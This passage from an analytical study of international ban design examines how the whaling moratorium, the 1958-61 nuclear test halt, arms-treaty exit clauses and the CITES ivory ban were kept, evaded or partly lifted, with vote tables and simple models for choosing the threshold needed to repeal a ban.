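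The rule affects poor states most, and many of them support whaling, but the conservation side has lost votes to it too, as Romania's case shows. It also gives whoever interprets the rules some influence over the result. In 2024 the acting chair, Nick Gales of Australia, set aside two regulations on arrears, as chairs had done at earlier meetings. Nine countries gained voting rights during the week. Australia opposes whaling, but his ruling probably helped some governments that support it.

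The Animal Welfare Institute (2022), a US campaign group, had argued against making such discretion permanent, though it accepted that other organisations encourage payment without suspending voting rights. Permanent discretion would make close votes harder to forecast because the number of eligible voters would depend on a decision at the start of each meeting.

An opponent's absence normally helps a proposal, but in 2022 enough members on the whaling side left the room to put the quorum in doubt, and the sanctuary proposal never came to a vote. The absentees included Antigua and Barbuda, Cambodia, Iceland, Kiribati, Laos, Morocco and St Lucia, according to Humane Society International. Negotiations earlier that week had suggested that the proposal might have enough support to pass.

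Boycotts of this kind help only the side that wants to keep the existing rule. They could not have lifted the whaling ban, because a meeting without a quorum leaves the zero catch limit in the Schedule. The ban's defenders could use the same tactic if they expected to lose a vote. But if an organisation's members must renew a ban, a boycott could end it.

The members agreed to settle the question at the start of their next meeting, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Published today chairs report of the 2022 IWC*. In 2024 they discussed three ways of changing the rules but agreed on none. Gales then ruled that he would check for a quorum at the start of each session and that the quorum would hold until the session ended.

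His ruling made a walkout much harder. The quorum is a majority of the members, which was 45 in 2024. To prevent a vote, 24 of the 68 governments in Lima would have had to stay away from the start of a session, and only 14 voted against the sanctuary. But a ruling for one meeting does not bind later chairs, and the members put off a permanent rule until 2026.

### The Hobart meeting of 2026

The commission met in Hobart, Australia, from 28 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a programme for the "sustainable use" of whales, and Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored it. Kämmerer (2026), in *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*, written for the German campaign group Pro Wildlife, described the proposal as a step towards ending the moratorium.

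The proposal was a resolution, so it could not have changed any catch limit. Alberts reported that Grenada, which was not a co-sponsor, withdrew it on the last day. In *IWC70*, the Swiss marine conservation group OceanCare attributed the withdrawal to strong opposition from many members. In 2024, Antigua and Barbuda had also withdrawn a proposal to resume commercial whaling. A sponsor that expects to lose has good reason to withdraw, because a recorded defeat would show how few votes it has.

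According to OceanCare, Antigua and Barbuda then tried to prevent an increase in the commission's budget and to block the budget altogether, but both attempts failed. A minority that cannot lift a ban may still be able to weaken the body that maintains it by blocking money for scientists and inspectors.

The South Atlantic sanctuary proposal failed again, by four votes, according to participants cited by taz. Greenpeace said that Finland and Luxembourg, both supporters, did not attend. If four was the number of additional yes votes needed, those two countries would have closed half the gap. Supporters fell further short than in 2024, even though they had had two years since that near miss to make sure that friendly governments sent a delegate and paid their dues.

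Alberts wrote that delegates came from all 89 member governments, while taz put the number at more than 60. The lower figure is more plausible, given the absence of Finland and Luxembourg and the turnout at earlier meetings.

### Forecasting the next vote

The balance between the two sides has shifted far in both directions since 1982. The table omits abstentions and counts votes against Japan's package as votes for the conservation side.

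| Vote | Conservation side | Whaling side | Conservation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the ban, 1982 | 25 | 7 | 78% |
| St Kitts and Nevis Declaration, 2006 | 32 | 33 | 49% |
| Florianópolis Declaration, 2018 | 40 | 27 | 60% |
| Japan's package, 2018 | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Resolution supporting the ban, 2024 | 37 | 12 | 76% |

The conservation coalition that won in 1982 did not have a large enough share of the votes in 2006 or 2018 to adopt the ban. It could still keep the ban without a majority, because that takes just over a quarter of the votes and its share never fell below 49 per cent.

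The 2024 resolution was an EU proposal about governments' duty to cooperate under the law of the sea. It also backed the moratorium, according to EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, and members adopted it with eight abstentions. This vote is probably a better guide to a vote on lifting the ban than the sanctuary vote at the same meeting, since a government can oppose commercial whaling without wanting a sanctuary, or the reverse.

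If the same members voted the same way on lifting the ban, 12 would be in favour and 37 against. To win, supporters of whaling would need 25 opponents to switch sides, 33 opponents to stay away, or 99 new members to join and all vote with them. Only 105 UN members were outside the commission at the time, and some of them would surely have voted to keep the ban.

The weak point in this forecast is the 31 members that did not vote at all in 2024. In the worst case for the ban, all 31 would have come to Lima with their dues paid and voted to lift it, and the eight abstainers would have joined them. The vote would then have been 51 to 37 for lifting the ban. That would have made commercial whaling legal again under a simple majority rule, but the existing rule would have required 66 of the 88 votes, leaving them 15 short.

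That assumption is too pessimistic, because Slovenia, Estonia and Romania were among the 31. A more realistic forecast would check how each non-voter voted when it last attended, whether its government has changed since then, and whether it owes money. These checks matter most when a vote is close. Two delegations more or less decided the sanctuary vote in 2024. The ban, however, would have survived any combination of absences and arrivals among the existing members unless many of its defenders had also stayed away or changed sides.

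## Leaving or opting out instead of winning the vote

A government that cannot win the vote to lift a ban may still be able to resume the activity. The fourth check is to list the ways it could do this and ask what each would cost. Whaling governments have used four:

1. Objecting when members adopt the ban (Norway).
2. Leaving and coming back with a reservation (Iceland).
3. Using an exemption in the treaty (Japan's research permits).
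4. Leaving for good (Japan).

### Norway's objection

Objecting is formally easy, since a government only has to send a letter within the 90-day window. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the 1982 ban. Peru dropped its objection a year later, but the other three kept whaling after the ban took effect. The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* lists 6,176 whales killed under objections in 1986, almost half of them by Soviet ships.

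Norway stopped commercial whaling after its 1987 season, under threat of American trade sanctions, and for several years killed only small numbers of whales for research. It resumed commercial hunting in 1993 and did not need the commission's permission, because its objection to the moratorium still stood. The United States formally declared that Norway was undermining the whaling convention, but President Clinton imposed no sanctions.

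Norway's catch peaked at 736 whales in 2014. Its whalers killed 418 minke whales in the 2026 season, according to RTL's *Norwegen* (2026). WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) puts Norway's annual quota at 1,400.

An objection does not expire. The Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987 but never withdrew its objection, and Russia has kept it. Russia could therefore restart commercial whaling without leaving the commission or winning a vote.

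### Iceland's return with a reservation

Iceland did not object to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, so the moratorium applied to it. It hunted under research permits until 1989 and left the International Whaling Commission in 1992. When it later asked to rejoin with a reservation to the moratorium, members refused twice, then admitted it by one vote in October 2002. Iceland had promised not to resume commercial whaling before 2006, and resumed that year. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018) calls the reservation "disputed", and many member governments have formally objected to it.

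Iceland left the commission and rejoined ten years later with the exemption it had failed to claim in 1982. It needed only a simple majority to rejoin, whereas lifting the ban would have taken three quarters of the votes.

Iceland's whalers have used the exemption irregularly. They killed 155 fin whales in 2015 and none in the next two years. They did not hunt in 2024 or 2025, partly because demand was weak, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. In 2026 they killed 93 fin whales against a quota of 150, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales* (2026). Bad weather kept the boats in harbour for about 25 of the season's 94 days.

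Iceland's government plans a bill for February 2027 that could end the hunt without a decision by the commission. *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026) reports that Kristján Loftsson, who runs the country's only active whaling company, expects the bill to fail as earlier ones did. A similar bill went out for consultation in October 2023 and never became law. In a poll reported in June, 41 per cent of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it. The government has a majority in parliament this time, so Loftsson may be too confident.

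### Japan's research permits

Japan gave up its objection to the whaling moratorium in 1986 after the United States said it would revoke Japanese access to American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. Japan then turned to Article VIII of the whaling convention, which lets any member government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. The government decides how many whales to allow, the whalers may sell the meat, and the convention's other rules, including the moratorium, do not apply.

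Japan's first Antarctic research plan proposed killing 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year, according to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Japan removed sperm whales from the plan and cut the number of minke whales to 300 a year, but it killed more than 6,700 minke whales over the programme's 18 years. A second programme, which began in 2005 and had no end date, aimed to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year.

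Australia sued in 2010, arguing that Japan's second programme was not for scientific research. The court asked whether the programme involved research and whether its design was reasonable for its stated aims. It declined to define scientific research or take a side on whaling policy. The judges accepted that researchers could get some of the data only by killing whales, and that selling the meat did not in itself disqualify a programme. But Japan had roughly doubled its minke target, and the court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether other methods could replace some of the killing.

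In March 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan and ordered it to revoke the permits for its Antarctic whaling programme and grant no more (Koh 2014, *ICJ Rules in Case Concerning Whaling in the Antarctic*). The judgment did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or whaling by Norway and Iceland (Payne 2014, *Australia v. Japan*).

Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014/15 season. It returned the next season with a new research programme and killed 335. In 2016 commission members declared that governments would need the commission's approval for research whaling, but the commission had no power to enforce this, according to The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits*. Japan's use of the research exemption had led to a lawsuit, a season without Antarctic whaling and decades of criticism, but the exemption still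 allowed Japan to hunt whales.

### What leaving cost Japan

The whaling convention lets a government leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan announced its departure on 26 December 2018, three months after members rejected its proposals in Florianópolis. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) blamed members that, it said, cared only about protecting whales and refused to take any step towards managing a hunt.

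Leaving freed Japan from the moratorium but also ended its right to issue research permits under Article VIII. Japan said it would stop whaling in the Antarctic and hunt only in its own waters. It caught 640 whales in 2018, counting the Antarctic season that ended in early 2019, and 307 in 2020.

The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Japan Ties Its Own Hands in Withdrawing from the IWC* (2019) warned of further problems. Other governments might sue, because the law of the sea requires states to work through "the appropriate international organizations" to conserve whales. Japan would also find it harder to argue for strict international rules on fish such as saury and mackerel. The Australian Government's *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* (2018) said Australia was "extremely disappointed".

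The Antarctic whaling that Japan gave up by leaving the IWC may have been a financial burden. The Iruka & Kujira (Dolphin & Whale) Action Network (2018), a Japanese campaign group, attributed the decision partly to the cost of refurbishing an ageing fleet. Some experts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *Japan to resume commercial whaling after pulling out of IWC* also thought leaving let the government save money on Antarctic whaling while looking tough. If so, Japan's departure is weak evidence of what a government would sacrifice to escape a ban.

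Since withdrawing, Japan has attended the commission's meetings as an observer and sent catch data to its scientists, and it says it sets its catch limits by their method (Fisheries Agency of Japan, *Japan’s continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW*). But it now decides alone which species to hunt, and it added fin whales in July 2024. WAMC reports that Japan authorised a catch of up to 412 whales for 2026.

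### Whether the voting rule saved the whales

The commission's catch list shows how governments moved from one route to another. The table leaves out hunts by indigenous communities and lists each Antarctic season under the year it began.

| Year | Under objection or reservation | Under research permits | Outside the commission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 0 | 6,361 |
| 1988 | 0 | 348 | 0 | 348 |
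| 1993 | 157 | 399 | 0 | 556 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 0 | 1,921 |
| 2018 | 606 | 640 | 0 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 729 | 0 | 270 | 999 |

Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the 20th century, or about 30,000 a year, according to WAMC. EIA UK (2024) counted more than 44,000 killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2024, a little over 1,100 a year. Supporters of the moratorium can fairly cite this difference, but the three-quarters rule explains only part of it.

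Much of the fall in catches came before the ban. The 1986 catch was already about a fifth of the century's average, mainly because whalers had hunted the largest species until few remained and the commission had then tightened its limits. In 1979 it banned factory ships from catching any whales except minkes. Like the ban, these limits needed three quarters of the votes, so whaling governments could use the rule at the time to slow protection.

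The catch fell again, from 6,361 whales in 1986 to 348 in 1988, as Japan, the Soviet Union and Norway stopped commercial hunting. All three had objected to the 1982 vote, so it could not have stopped them on its own. American pressure better explains why they stopped. Under a 1979 US law, a country found to be undermining the whaling convention lost at least half of its fishing quota in American waters. The United States applied the law to the Soviet Union in 1985 and threatened to apply it to Japan.

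The threat to cut off fishing access pushed Japan out of commercial whaling but not out of research whaling. It lost its force by the end of the 1980s, when American boats had taken over the fishing grounds, and Norway had little such access to lose in 1993. The threat also depended on the ban, because the American law punished countries for undermining the convention, and Japan's hunt would not have undermined it without a zero catch limit. Australia's lawsuit relied on the same limit.

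Falling demand probably matters more now. Japan consumed around 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and consumes about 5,000 now, WAMC reports. Whalers in all three countries leave part of their legal quotas unused, so the ban isn't the only thing limiting whaling. In 2025, Japanese whalers caught 88 of the 144 minke whales they were allowed, according to Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido*. Still, the ban may have helped reduce demand, since a generation of Japanese grew up when whale meat was scarce.

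Public opinion also turned against whaling in many countries. Australia, for example, had ended its own whaling before the moratorium and later took Japan to court. Many of the votes for the ban came from countries where opinion had changed, so it is hard to separate the effect of opinion from the effect of the voting rule.

The three-quarters rule was therefore the main reason the ban stayed formally in force, but it contributed less to the fall in catches. The ban had its largest effect when a powerful state was willing to punish governments that ignored it.

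### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Some halts involve no vote. From late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, then the only nuclear powers, relied on public promises to stop testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March, and in August the other two offered to stop for a year once talks began in Geneva on 31 October. The last tests before the halt were two Soviet ones in early November.

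The promises became looser. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce it before doing so. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It tested on 1 September, and the United States followed with an underground test two weeks later. The Soviet Union had clearly prepared in advance. It carried out dozens of tests within about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, whereas the United States did not begin a full series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. In March 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that their country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

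The halt lasted almost three years, which is fairly long for an arrangement with no treaty, but it ended for everyone within two weeks of one government's decision to leave. Norway's return to commercial whaling in 1993 did not end the whaling moratorium for other countries.

Opting out did less damage to the whaling ban than to the halt in nuclear testing because governments had different reasons for holding back. Australia has its own reasons not to hunt whales, and they don't change when Norway catches a few hundred. The nuclear powers wanted to test, and each refrained because its rivals did. Once one of them resumed, the others would fall behind if they kept their promise. The first to resume also chose the date, so it could prepare in secret while the others kept to the halt.

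A voting rule would not have helped much. In a group of three, a three-quarters threshold requires all three votes, so any one government could have blocked a vote to end the halt, but it could not have stopped a rival from testing. In a larger body, members that do not carry out the activity can keep a ban in force and put pressure on the few that do, but a halt among two or three powers has no such members.

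The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number and size of five naval powers' warships. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which surveys the exit terms of past treaties, describes how any party could end the treaty for all five after about 14 years by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended for everyone two years later.

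In 1963 the three nuclear powers signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of them has tested there since. But they could still test underground, so they gave up much less than in 1958.

### What exit clauses require

The 1963 treaty also introduced withdrawal wording that later arms treaties copied. A party may leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country. It must wait out a notice period, and many versions also require a written explanation, but none of the versions in the table lets other parties overrule its decision.

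| Treaty | Notice period | Conditions | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Extraordinary events, explained to the parties and the UN Security Council | North Korea in 2003, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Extraordinary events, explained to the other party | United States in 2002 |
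| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Extraordinary events, explained to the parties and the Security Council | Nobody |
| Landmine ban (1997) | 6 months | Full explanation; no exit during an armed conflict | Five countries in 2025 and 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Extraordinary events; no exit during an armed conflict | Nobody |

These notice periods are mostly short. Finke cites a 2010 comparison of exit terms across many kinds of treaty by the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau. Of the 86 agreements whose notice periods they analysed, roughly seven in ten require at least four months, which falls at the 28th percentile.

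North Korea's case shows that an exit clause can do little to restrain a determined government. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. It cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal and that the United States considers North Korea in breach of the treaty. The dispute over its status gave other governments a legal argument for sanctions but did not stop the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

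The United States followed the withdrawal procedure when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty kept the country from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile states. No sudden event had occurred in missile defence, so the clause did not limit withdrawal to emergencies. Because the treaty had only two parties, the American withdrawal ended it. Russia responded the day after the withdrawal took effect by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads.

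Five countries left the landmine ban much more quickly than they had joined it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice between June and August 2025, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the ban, and they argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security situation. They gave six months' notice and left, which was far easier than persuading the other members, more than 160 in all, to relax the ban, and they did not try to do that.

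Ukraine had the strongest reason to leave the landmine ban, but it was at war, so a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. The treaty has no procedure for this, and several members objected. The wartime restriction may also have led the other five to leave sooner, since a government that expects a war has to leave before the war starts.

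### When a strict voting rule pushes members out

Governments put exit clauses in most treaties. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral agreements since 1945. He compares an exit clause to insurance, because a government unsure how a treaty will turn out can accept a stricter commitment, or join at all, if it knows it can leave. The possibility of leaving also gives a dissatisfied member more influence over the others. But if leaving is too easy, members may leave whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, and the others will hesitate to rely on it.

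A strict voting rule makes this problem sharper, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a member would gain V by resuming the activity, leaving would cost it C, and the chance that members will soon lift the ban is p. If it stays and waits, it can expect pV. If it leaves, it gets V − C. It does better by leaving when

C < (1 − p)V

Suppose being free of the ban is worth V = 100 to a member. If the ban has a 40 per cent chance of ending by vote, the member gains by leaving only if it would lose less than 60 by doing so. If a higher threshold cuts that chance to 5 per cent, the member gains by leaving as long as it would lose less than 95. The harder a ban is to lift by vote, the more a determined member gains by leaving. Designers who raise the threshold therefore also need to increase what members lose by leaving, or the ban will remain formally in force while the governments it was meant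 to restrain leave.

Japan stayed in the commission for more than thirty years after the ban took effect, although it had almost no chance of winning the vote. This seems to conflict with the calculation, but the research permits explain much of it, because they gave Japan part of what it wanted while it remained a member. If an exemption is worth 50 to the member in the example while the ban lasts, staying is worth 52.5 even with a 5 per cent chance of winning. The member then gains by leaving only if its losses from leaving are below 47.5.

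Japan left after the court and the commission challenged its permits and members rejected its 2018 package. This sequence fits the idea that closing one way to avoid a ban makes the next more attractive, but the cost of the Antarctic fleet would also explain the timing.

Norway is the clearest case of a country staying in the International Whaling Commission because it could opt out of a ban. Its objection to the whaling moratorium lets it hunt whales legally, so it has never needed to leave. It still takes part in the commission's meetings and reports its catches. Iceland spent ten years outside the commission and returned only when members let it keep a similar exemption. Without these exemptions, both countries would probably be whaling outside the commission, as Japan does.

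But members that stay on such terms have not stopped the activity. The whaling ban could last despite this because Norway and Iceland hunt few whales and their hunts do not give other countries a reason to start. A nuclear test moratorium that exempted the Soviet Union would have done very little for the United States, even if the Soviet Union had stayed in the talks.

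## Lifting a ban in parts: the ivory trade

The ban on the ivory trade comes from the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES), a treaty with 185 members. Unlike Norway and Iceland, which hunt whales under exemptions they claimed for themselves, governments that wanted to sell ivory asked the other members for exceptions, one country and one shipment at a time. They twice won enough votes for a sale.

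### Two lists and a footnote

CITES regulates trade across borders through lists of species called appendices. Its text, the *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (Centre for International Law, 1973), reserves Appendix I for species threatened with extinction. A government may let in a specimen of these species only if the importer will not use it mainly for commercial purposes, which rules out ordinary trade. Appendix II is for species that could become threatened without controls. Commercial trade in these is legal if the exporting country issues a permit after its scientists advise that the export will not harm the species' survival.

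Moving a species between the lists requires a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The threshold is the same whether the change tightens or loosens trade restrictions, and whether it is large or small.

The treaty also defines a species as "any species, subspecies, or geographically separate population thereof". Members can therefore put Namibia's elephants on one list and Kenya's on the other. They can also attach an annotation, a binding note that sets special conditions for a listing. With an annotation, members can move a country's elephants to Appendix II but treat their ivory as if it were on Appendix I.

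### The first exceptions

African elephants were on Appendix II from 1976, but attempts to run a controlled legal trade failed, according to *Field note from CITES CoP 17 on elephants and the ivory trade* (2017). In October 1989, in Lausanne, members voted 76 to 11, with four abstentions, to move the elephants to Appendix I. This was 18 votes more than the 58 required.

Eight years later, in 1997, the members made their first exception by moving the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe back to Appendix II. They moved South Africa's in 2000. In both cases they judged that the populations were not at risk of extinction (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, *Conservation and Sustainable Use of Wildlife*). The annotation to their listing kept the ivory under the ban except for amounts that the conference approved. In 1999 Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe sold Japan about 50 tonnes of ivory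 from government stores.

In 2002 the conference approved a second sale in principle, of 20 tonnes from Botswana, 10 from Namibia and 30 from South Africa. The sellers then had to wait until the Standing Committee, a smaller group of members that runs CITES between conferences, was satisfied with the buyers' controls and with a new system for monitoring elephant poaching. The committee cleared Japan as a buyer on 2 June 2007, according to TRAFFIC's *CITES* (2007).

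### The bargain of 2007

The next conference opened in The Hague a day later. The southern African states wanted to sell more ivory, while their opponents wanted a 20-year moratorium on discussing the ban, according to CBS News' *Ivory Sale Appoved Despite Poaching Fears*.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–15 June 2007* (2007) describes a draft that would have allowed up to 175 tonnes of ivory on top of the 60 and let the Standing Committee decide on later export quotas. That would have taken decisions on future sales away from the conference, where just over a third of the voters could block a sale.

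African ministers agreed on a narrower deal on 14 June, and the conference adopted it by consensus. All four states could sell the government ivory they had registered by 31 January 2007, in addition to the 60 tonnes. In return, nobody would propose further ivory sales from these four populations until nine years after the sale. The Standing Committee was also to propose a "decision-making mechanism" for future ivory trade in time for the conference after next.

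The four states auctioned about 102 tonnes in late 2008 for roughly $15 million. China bought about 62 tonnes and Japan the rest. When CBS News reported the deal, it named only Japan as a buyer, and the Standing Committee approved China later, in July 2008. The conference had agreed to allow sales to any buyer that passed the checks, so the decision to admit China, a far larger market, was left to the committee.

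The nine-year moratorium did not rule out every new proposal. It covered only elephants already on Appendix II, so Tanzania and Zambia, whose elephants were on Appendix I, could still ask to sell ivory in 2010, but both failed. In 2016, a year before the moratorium ended, Namibia and Zimbabwe proposed deleting the whole annotation for their elephants, including the clause that imposed the moratorium. Those proposals failed too. Mongabay's *Bid to allow sale of ivory stockpiles rejected at wildlife trade summit* (2019) reported that southern African states failed again in 2019.

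Members never adopted the decision-making mechanism that the sellers wanted. IWMC (2021), a group that favours wildlife trade, presents it as one of the two main clauses of the compromise. The Standing Committee agreed in 2011 to commission a study, and southern African states were still pressing for a mechanism in 2016. The sellers have a fair complaint. The rest of the compromise took effect without any further decision, whereas the mechanism needed another agreement, and opponents of trade had no reason to give it.

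### Whether the 2008 sale increased poaching

Supporters of the sale hoped it would flood the market, lower prices and make poaching less profitable. The economist Solomon Hsiang and the ecologist Nitin Sekar tested this in 2016.

The researchers used records from a CITES programme called MIKE, in which field teams in Africa and Asia log the elephant carcasses they find and judge whether poachers killed the animals. They looked for a sudden change in the share killed by poachers around the time of the sale. This share is a better measure of poaching than the raw count, which also rises when rangers patrol more. They estimated that illegal ivory production rose by 66 per cent, according to PBS's *Legal ivory sale increased smuggling, elephant poaching*.

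Hsiang and Sekar, in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity*, also estimated that ivory smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71 per cent. They did not find the same pattern in natural elephant deaths, the poaching of other species or Chinese purchases of other precious materials, none of which the sale should have affected. This makes it less likely that richer Chinese consumers were simply buying more luxuries of every kind.

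A legal sale could plausibly increase poaching because smugglers can pass off new ivory as old, legal stock, and customers may decide that buying ivory is acceptable again. Hsiang said he had been "a big proponent of legalisation in general" before he did the research, according to Save the Elephants' *Legal ivory sale drove dramatic increase in elephant poaching, study shows*.

The conservation group WWF disagreed in its position paper for the 2016 conference. It said repeated analyses by MIKE and by ETIS, a second CITES programme that tracks ivory seizures, did not support the claim that the sale had caused the poaching crisis. WWF opposed new ivory sales, so it had no obvious motive to defend the old one.

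The study examines a single sale into a world market, so no elephant population was insulated from it and could serve as a comparison. More data of the same kind cannot fix this. The sale also coincided with the global financial crisis and with growing Chinese business in Africa. At sites where rangers find only a few carcasses a year, the share killed by poachers fluctuates by chance. The 1999 sale cannot serve as a second test, because MIKE has comparable data only from the early 2000s. The later sale probably failed to reduce poaching and may well have increased it, but the figure of 66 per cent is too precise to rely on.

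### The votes in Samarkand

Namibia brought three proposals to the conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025) gives the votes.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes needed | Opponents who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant ivory | 22 | 81 | 14 | 69 of 103 | 47 |
| White rhino horn | 31 | 70 | 18 | 68 of 101 | 37 |
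| Black rhino horn | 28 | 80 | 9 | 72 of 108 | 44 |

The ballots were secret, so governments could have voted for trade without answering to campaigners at home. Few did, which suggests that most of the opposition was genuine.

Namibia wanted to sell 46 tonnes of registered ivory, the Mail & Guardian reported. The text of its proposal, in AFCD's *Proposals for Amendment of Appendices I and II*, also sought "full Appendix II status" for Namibia's elephants, which would have opened a regular trade in ivory under permits. The white rhino proposal, which had a limit of 200 kg of horn a year, did slightly better.

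Namibia's case deserves more weight than it got in the votes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that the country's elephants and both kinds of rhino have recovered. The government said the ivory came from natural deaths and herd management, and that it would spend the proceeds on conservation and local communities. Namibia's supporters argued that trade restrictions were meant to last only until a species recovered, and objected to making success "feel like punishment, not partnership".

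Kenya, Benin and Niger replied that legal sales would stimulate demand everywhere, and that poachers would meet that demand by killing elephants from weaker populations. Both sides may be right, in which case Namibia is forgoing income to protect other countries' elephants and could reasonably ask for compensation. The conference did agree to hold a workshop on paying for elephant management and ivory stockpiles. The workshop is due to report before the next conference, in Panama in 2028.

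After their defeats in 2019, southern African governments said they were reconsidering their membership. Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe were still members at the Samarkand meeting. They would gain less by leaving than Japan gained by leaving the whaling commission, because Japan could consume its whale catch at home and they would need foreign buyers for their ivory. China and Japan are members and could not import the ivory commercially unless they also left or lodged a reservation. China also closed its domestic ivory market at the end of 2017.

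### Exceptions that did pass

The same conference let Kazakhstan export horn from the saiga, an antelope whose numbers there rose from 21,000 in 2003 to nearly 4 million in 2025. Mongolia objected that this could encourage poaching of its own fragile herds. Kazakhstan won over the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom by accepting extra conditions. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026), Kazakhstan may export only marked, government-owned horns, the buyers must be checked, and exports may total no more than 30 tonnes until the 2028 conference, when members will review the trade.

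A proposal to loosen a ban may pass if it changes little in practice. Argentina proposed moving Parlatore's podocarp, a South American conifer, from Appendix I to Appendix II. The proposal failed in committee with 69 votes in favour and 38 against, and would have reached the required two-thirds if three opponents had switched. Argentina then added a ban on commercial exports of wild-taken specimens, and the conference adopted the change by consensus. The trade in wild trees barely changed, but Argentina can next ask for a small quota instead of a new listing.

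Members loosened the elephant annotation at the same conference that rejected ivory sales. Namibia and South Africa, which could previously send live elephants only to conservation programmes in the wild, can now send them to any "appropriate and acceptable" destination. Zimbabwe may sell elephant leather commercially. The new annotation, in force since 5 March 2026, has no clause allowing raw ivory sales, so the ban on them is complete again after two sales.

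### What to look for in a draft

The ivory ban could recover because each of its two exceptions covered a fixed stock. Once that stock had shipped, another sale needed another two-thirds vote. The research exemption in the whaling convention had no such limit, and Japan used it for three decades. Anyone reading a draft agreement should therefore check whether each exemption, pilot scheme or special rule for one country expires on its own, and what members must do to extend it.

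The next check is who can grant an exception, and by what majority. CITES requires a two-thirds vote for an exception, the same as for full repeal, though a small exception can win votes from members who would oppose repeal. Other drafts may require fewer votes for an exception. Suppose lifting a ban takes 45 of 60 members, but an 18-member committee can grant exceptions by simple majority. If only three members are capable of the banned activity, ten governments on the committee could effectively repeal the ban by exempting those three.

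It should also be easier to close an exception than to open one. In CITES, the Standing Committee can stop the permitted elephant trade without a conference vote, and since March it has not needed a proposal from the secretariat. But it can act only if a trading country breaks the rules or the trade has "proven detrimental impacts" on other elephants. The 2007 deal had a similar clause, and Hsiang and Sekar published their results seven years after the ivory was delivered. Those results are still disputed. A pilot is safer if members agree beforehand what they will measure and what result will end it, and if doubt about its effects is enough to suspend it.

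The order of voting can also affect the outcome. The CITES conference votes first on whichever proposal restricts trade least. In Samarkand, members considered a rule that would have cancelled votes on stricter proposals once a looser one for the same trade was adopted, but could not agree on it. Under that rule, a modest exception could have blocked stronger protection until the next conference.

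Even a stricter rule can create a loophole. In 2016 some members wanted to move all African elephants to Appendix I. CITES (2016) explained that the move would not change the ivory ban but would give every government 90 days to lodge a reservation, and that any two governments with reservations could then trade ivory legally. WWF gave the same warning in the Daily Maverick. The conference rejected the proposal.

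## How high to set the bar for lifting a ban

Whoever drafts a ban has to choose the threshold for lifting it before anyone knows how long the ban will be useful. Members can later lift the ban while the activity is still dangerous, or keep it after the activity has become safe. A higher threshold makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely.

### The two errors in numbers

Suppose a body has 15 members, and each judges independently whether the banned activity is safe. If it is unsafe, each member votes to lift the ban with probability 0.3. If it is safe, the probability is 0.8. The chance that at least k members vote to lift is

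P(k or more) = Σ C(15, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(15 − j), summed from j = k to 15

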